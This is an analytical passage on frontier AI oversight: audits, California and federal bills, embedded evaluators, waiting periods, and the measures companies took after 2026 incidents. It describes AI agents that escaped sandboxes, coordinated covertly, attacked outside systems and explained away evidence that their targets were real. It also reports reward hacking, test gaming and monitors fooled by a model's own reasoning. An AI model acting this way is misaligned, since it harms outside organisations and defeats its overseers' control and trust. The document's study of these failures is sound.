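California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Such orders would respond to an incident, whereas an agency's approval before release is meant to prevent one.

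A company couldn't dismiss an evaluator the state had assigned, or hire a more agreeable one. Evaluators on site could also notice things that no report mentions. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive concedes that, however long the company's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". But evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its assumptions, even if the state appoints them. California could rotate them between companies, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works, and more people would learn its secrets with every rotation.

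The author's summary of the bill doesn't make clear who would pay the evaluators. If companies paid them directly, evaluators might worry about seeming too expensive. A levy on all large developers or state funding would avoid this, but legislators could cut state funding under pressure from the industry.

In *RTFB*, a review of the new Californian bills, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1, assuming legislators fix its technical problems. He reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill and the state's attorney general is a sponsor. The bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, matching the EU's.

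### Insurers

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to want a good audit because, unlike an ordinary auditor, it loses money if it misses a serious fault. It could refuse to cover a developer that wouldn't let an auditor in, or charge more for a model with weak safeguards. A law could create this market by requiring frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic harm. None of the laws and bills described above relies on insurers in this way.

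An insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a policy covers up to $2 billion, and each year there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $200 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $2 million a year, while the total expected loss to society is $200 million. An audit that cost $5 million and halved the chance of catastrophe would reduce society's expected loss by $100 million a year but the insurer's by only $1 million, so an insurer that cared only about its own losses wouldn't ask for it.

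Insurers also usually set prices from records of past losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Insurance would probably work better for large harms that an insurer could still pay for, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. But it could encourage developers to concentrate on preventing those harms and neglect the ones no policy could cover.

### Amodei's proposals and the waiting period

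All these designs assume that an auditor has time to finish before the next model makes the findings obsolete. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common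 safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself, and a broader power to set the pace of development. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei still rejects a pause, because he thinks it infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

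The most unusual part is the waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future models. This would give evaluators time to examine the model before the company used it to build a successor. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

An auditor could check this rule more easily than a claim that a model is safe, because the company's logs should record which model its researchers used and when. But legislators would have to define "significantly" more capable, or a company could make many small improvements without triggering the wait. They would also need to decide which work counts as improving capabilities, because a model that fixes faults in a safety test may be writing code that the company's other teams also use.

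Anthropic has begun with a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company will wait 14 days before it applies a new frontier model to such research, and that it has delayed a training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what these measures would achieve with a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project.

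| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are modest, probably in part because a company can keep using its previous model while the new one is held back. The first row also assumes that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to its training run would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. All these figures are highly uncertain.

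Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. He thinks developers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days, comparing Amodei to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

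Another California bill, SB 27, would go further than AB 1. According to Mowshowitz, it would delay the use of new models in AI research, limit the share of computing power companies devote to that research, and set minimum spending on safety and security. The state could eventually limit how fast, or how far, capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively.

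### Federal law and the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause is aimed at. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

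If California enacted AB 1 and Congress passed this clause, AB 1 would probably have little effect on developers. Developers would choose their own IVOs instead of having the state assign evaluators, and the deadline for reporting an incident would be 72 hours instead of 24. California's registry might survive because it regulates auditors, while the clause concerns developers' obligations.

The federal bill is stronger than existing state law in some respects. It would require a report when a model's weights are stolen, even if nobody has been hurt, and it provides for emergency orders and licensed IVOs. Officials could raise its thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law, and the states couldn't fill the gap in the meantime.

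The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a national standard avoids a "patchwork" of state rules. The three existing state laws share most of their definitions and duties, but only Illinois requires an audit, and California allows more time to report incidents. AB 1 and SB 27 would add to the differences. A draft published in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

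### Capture, cost and who writes the standards

When Amodei first called for a power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made that accusation when he called the November plan "regulatory capture". OpenAI gave critics similar grounds for suspicion in September, when it backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind.

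Mowshowitz replies that the Californian bills restrict only frontier developers, so they put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply answers the complaint made on behalf of small startups, which the bills mostly leave alone, but it is less convincing for a company about to become a frontier developer. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation, which is twice the annual research spending at which AB 1 would require embedded evaluators. A smaller company's evaluators would surely cost much less, but some costs, such as secure access and staff time, don't shrink in proportion to the company's size.

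The tiers in the FRONTIER Act reduce this problem, since a company that has spent $1 billion over three years needs a compliance audit but no IVO. Public funding would reduce it too. Neither prevents a subtler kind of capture, in which the largest companies shape what everyone regards as good practice because they train most of the experts and supply most of the evidence.

Safety and consumer groups also worry that AI companies will write their own rules, but they want stricter law in response. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, and included several individuals. They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and examination of models before internal use or release. They also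 wanted states to remain free to go beyond federal law.

The FRONTIER Act meets some of these demands. It makes audits compulsory and has officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. But companies would still choose their own risk thresholds within those requirements, so an auditor would have to report that a company complied if it kept to its threshold, even a weak one. The bill also restricts the states.

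Government standards would remove that weakness, but officials would have to write them before researchers agree on how to measure the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to work, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, didn't exist yet. A standard that required a specific test score could be out of date within months, and one that required "adequate" alignment would leave the decision to whoever interpreted it. Officials could start with rules that an auditor can already check, such as requirements to monitor every internal agent, keep complete logs and observe a waiting period.

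## How findings change training, safeguards and release

Even a regulator that can stop a model can't repair it, so that work falls to the developer. After an auditor or a monitor finds a fault, the developer's staff have to judge how urgent it is (*triage*), work out the cause, and change the training data, the rewards, the safeguards or who has access. They then test the model again and revise the risk report if its argument no longer holds. OpenAI and Anthropic did much of this publicly in the summer of 2026, after their models attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

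### The incidents and the controls around them

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

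OpenAI had left several protections off so that the test would show the models' full ability, which meant it depended heavily on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewers used in its products. OpenAI also did not use its existing monitors that read models' written reasoning. In a later experiment, adding the product's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

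In four incidents, Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The models didn't have to escape from the test environment, because a misunderstanding had left it connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no access. The incident that most worried Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

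### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. According to OpenAI's technical report, a team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a run of the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had set up another message board.

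The July repair fixed the service but left the models just as inclined to look for a way around it. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

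OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would no longer be sufficient. Some false alarms will interrupt expensive work under the new rule. In October, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The company has widened that monitoring since the summer.

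Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, that found three. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reported that neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the activity.

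### Disagreements about the cause

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the behaviour had grown during training. In a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and passed one another information they weren't supposed to share, and training had rewarded some of this. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

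OpenAI said a main reason for the attack was that the agents were trying to look up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the required answers, but expected the program to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version apparently made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

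Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. In the meantime, it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Fresh copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

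Anthropic therefore added to its explanation that the Claude models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they pursued tasks recklessly. If it had kept to its July explanation, it might have corrected only the network settings and not changed the model.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It suspected that faulty training tasks, which models can pass by cheating, had contributed to the incidents, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. The experiment is good evidence that such tasks can make a model reckless, but it can't show that they did so in Mythos 5. The tasks are also a doubtful explanation for the biased reasoning, which did not become more frequent during the training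 runs Anthropic examined.

Outside experts disagreed too. One quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* thought that talk of rogue AI obscured the decisions of the people who had told capable agents to hack and put them in flawed environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, pointed out that models from several developers had behaved similarly, which suggested a persistent tendency rather than one company's mistake. The companies worked on both better isolation, which the first view supports, and better training, which the second supports.

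### Pauses, isolation and new rewards

OpenAI shut down the model that drove the attack and models derived from it, and locked away its weights. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. The company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was its first over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since Astra's hacking ability had also alarmed it. Outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused for either reason alone. It restarted its largest run on 28 August.

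Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some of these environments were still waiting for staff to review them by hand.

| Finding | Change | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible | Rewards for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Decoy targets placed around the hardest tasks from the original test |
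| OpenAI's monitors didn't read the agents' reasoning during the test | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic relied on one setting to keep Claude off the internet | A program that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person | Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents |
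| Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real | More alignment training, and a new pre-release test with no permitted solution | A separate test of biased reasoning, kept out of training |

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, failed its retest because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed. Even the successes in the table are modest evidence, because a monitor's designers know what to look for when they replay an old incident.

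Anthropic also set rules for outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, tests should have no internet access, and testers should verify this each time. They should also check that every task has a solution and write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact. If a tester mistakenly tells a model that it has no internet access, the model may conclude that a real website is part of the exercise.

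Anthropic did some of its work on faulty training tasks before the incidents. By April, its staff could no longer vet new training environments fast enough, so it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to rebuild and recheck them. It flagged problems in over 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

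### When training teaches the audit

The quickest way to fix a fault is to train the model on the cases where it appeared. This can work, but it can also teach the model to recognise those cases. Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary coding agent, penalises it whenever it disables a logging tool in the auditor's 500 tasks. Heron might learn to leave all monitoring software alone. It might instead learn to leave only that tool alone, or to behave well when it suspects a test. Any of these would produce a perfect score on the 500 tasks, so the company can't tell from the score which one Heron learned.

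In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was rewarding the model for honesty, and the model earned the reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Because Anthropic noticed early, it lost only three days of training when it went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments responsible.

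Even if the company never trains on the audit, it can get a misleading pass by trying repeatedly. Let *r* be the chance that one round of retraining really removes a fault, and *m* the chance that a model with the fault passes anyway. If a repaired model always passes, each attempt is independent, and the company keeps retraining until one version passes, then

P(the passing model still has the fault) = (1 − *r*)*m* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*]

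Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance (*r*) of producing a sound model, and the audit passes every sound model and 10% (*m*) of faulty ones. A single attempt then has an 8% chance of producing a faulty model that passes. A company that keeps trying until a model passes has a 29% chance of ending up with a faulty one. If it also trains on the audit's tasks and this raises *m* to 50%, that chance rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor should ask how many versions failed before one passed.

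Monitors can lose their value because penalising a model for its written reasoning can teach it to hide its motives. Anthropic discovered in the spring that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on written reasoning, and it changed its systems to make this less likely. When it later added a monitor to its training environments, it adapted the monitor to avoid encouraging evasion.

### Better retests and their costs

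The most direct remedy is to withhold some tests from the people who train the model. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had not used in training. This is better evidence than an improvement on the training tasks. But Anthropic designed both the test and the training tasks, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what biased reasoning looks like. An outside organisation would be better placed to keep such tests.

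Keeping the test tasks secret makes faults harder for engineers to fix. If an auditor tells them only that Heron failed three tasks out of 200, they know that it still has a fault but not what to change. If the auditor shows them the three transcripts, they can fix the problem, but the auditor then has to replace those tasks. Scores also reveal information about the test. A company that submits 20 versions and keeps the one with the best score is choosing partly for luck on that test, even if nobody at the company has read it.

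A developer can also commission fresh tests after each fix. OpenAI built a new test of hacking ability after Astra scored 100% on a benchmark, because it worried that the model might have seen the material before. The new test used 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Such tests take skilled people time to write and tend to be small. With 20 tasks, a single lucky success raises the score by five percentage points. Old and new scores aren't directly comparable, so the developer has to run earlier models on the new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

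OpenAI's retest for misbehaviour was less of a departure. It used the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face attack and checked whether models went for decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This suggests that Astra would not repeat this failure under similar conditions, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed its own problem because they included no exercise that mixed real and simulated signals and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain.

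Developers can measure behaviour in real use instead of guessing at situations to test, but serious misbehaviour may be rare. If it occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a company has to monitor about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and somebody may be harmed before then. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also warns Astra users that false alarms may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking.

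The retest results should go back into the risk report. Anthropic published its report in August but did not reach its fuller explanation of the incidents until September. By then it had concluded that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Because the August report relied heavily on such audits, the next one will need either stronger audit evidence or an argument that depends less on audits.

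### Outside investigation after an incident

A company that investigates its own incidents may stop at the cause that is easiest to fix. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

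The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants investigators to answer. They would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. To find the cause, investigators would then ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with its origin.

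Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar episodes. The most thorough investigations would include *ablations*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. All this could take weeks or months. METR also suggested that narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

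METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators learned a lot about what the agents under investigation did and why, but these limits kept them from judging whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

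OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced their drafting, though they stood by their findings. But OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

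A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators consider making this compulsory for serious incidents. Such a requirement would stop a company from choosing which dates and questions investigators may look into, and would help officials who have to act on the findings. METR's president, Painter (2026), told senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done.

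Anthropic gave METR broader terms for investigating its four incidents. The investigators can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with them. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. With this access, METR could look further into how the behaviour arose, but the investigation was still voluntary on Anthropic's part.

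Testers may need investigating as well. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during an exercise run by the UK's AISI, the institute (2026) published an incident report, tightened its security and then examined the model's behaviour. AISI was partly investigating itself, but Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about the severe failures inside OpenAI only because its agents happened to attack another company. The attack on OpenAI's own research systems later in July had no outside victim to report it. Reporting duties could reveal such cases, but only if they cover failures that stay inside a company.

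## Evidence from AI companies on whether the controls work

The public learned of the worst incidents of 2026 partly by luck, so those incidents can't show how well audits and gates work in general. Several groups of researchers have looked for more systematic evidence, most of them by checking whether companies kept their promises. A few results also bear on whether promises, laws or outside scrutiny changed what companies did. There is much less evidence on whether the models became less dangerous as a result.

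### Scores for keeping promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing by outsiders, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each one. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about 76% before discussing the rest.

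The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish how they met their commitments. A company with excellent security may also have good reason to say little about it. The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and so passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

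The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 on the US grade-point scale, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's two-page summary shows no company scoring above a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping far more powerful AI under control.

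The reviewers' comments on deployment gates are more informative than the grades. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before a model was used widely within the company. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. A company could have any of these faults while fully following its own framework.

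The grades deserve some caution. Each reviewer decided how to weight the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

A third project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures only what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the drop came from changes to many of the indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. A high score, such as IBM's 95,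 doesn't mean a company's models are safe, since a company can describe weak safeguards in full.

### Commitments that change without notice

These scores describe companies' practices at one moment, but companies keep revising their safety commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks and compared each change with the developer's explanation of the revision. Developers had explained eight of the revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

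| What the developer's explanation did | Share of the 392 changes |
|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 36% |
| Named the commitment or its general type, but not how it changed | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 30% |

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the pace of AI progress to illustrate a dangerous acceleration. It deleted that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. It made this optional and did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its list of changes.

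Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, because people who write such lists may simply be thinking about the parts they are proud of. The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The models disagreed most about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the share that developers did not clearly identify fell from 64% to 49%.

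The study is close to a compliance check on California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, but most of its findings are not breaches. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change, and the Code requires a list of changes that explains how and why the framework changed. A general description can satisfy both. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. With so few revisions, the rise may be due to chance, but the figures don't show the improvement that supporters of the law would hope for.

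Unannounced changes can also undermine an audit. If a company drops a difficult commitment in May, an auditor who compares its conduct with its current framework in June will have no failure to report. A marked-up copy of the old text would solve much of this problem. Zhu tested one that Anthropic had published and found that it showed all five material changes, while the accompanying summaries missed two. But Anthropic published no marked-up copy for version 3.0 of its scaling policy, its largest revision, which dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its explanation of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes.

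According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standardised external audits.

### What published tests can support

A company that runs every test it promised may still draw too strong a conclusion from the results. Behavioural tests show what a model did in the situations tested, but claims about hidden goals or loss of control also cover situations outside the tests. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) states a strong version of this objection in its title.

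Even a perfect test record can leave room for many failures in deployment. Heron, the imaginary coding agent, never disabled its monitoring software in 2,000 simulated tasks. If the tasks are independent and Heron has a chance *p* of disabling the software in each one, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%. The test is therefore good evidence against any rate above 0.15%, but at that rate a company running 100,000 sessions a month would still average about 150 failures a month. The calculation also assumes that Heron behaves the same way in simulations as in real work, which is the assumption researchers most doubt.

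Outsiders often can't examine that assumption because companies publish too little about their tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies reported many evaluations of their leading models but usually gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a good score may reflect memorized answers.

Despite these objections, a failed test can still show that a safety claim is false, and a passed one can rule out frequent failures under known conditions. But the objections mean that a score for running and publishing evaluations is a poor measure of how much those evaluations prove.

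### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required outside audits of automated tools for employment decisions since July 2023, which gives some idea of what may happen when frontier developers face the same duty. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner whose department enforces the city's Local Law 144, told a hearing that employers may use these tools only if an auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

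The auditor calculates the share of each racial and sex group that the software selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory impact, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers, searching as a job applicant would and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and the required notice to applicants from 13.

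The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool carries decisive weight, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no visible audit may use no such tool, may believe that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the audit on a page the students didn't find, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a visible audit "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell how many of these employers are breaking the law.

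Employers also had a financial reason to hide a bad result. Fines for one continuing violation could reach about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit would give plaintiffs evidence. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The same auditors thought many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

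*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits and found that many were too weak to show whether a tool was biased. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If all the missing applicants had belonged to whichever group was being compared, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had instead resembled the known applicants, the figure would have been 28%. Some auditors had tested software on scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the software treats real people.

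The city's enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. The state comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department. City officials could have consulted the city's technology office but had not. The department responsible for enforcement agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

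Illinois should have less trouble with null compliance, because its thresholds make it fairly clear which companies need an audit. But a state office without specialist staff could still overlook a bad audit. New York's experience also suggests that the public may learn little about harm from the first few years of audits. Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, because no reliable record of bias existed before the law and the audits published since are an unrepresentative sample.

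### Signs that companies changed what they did

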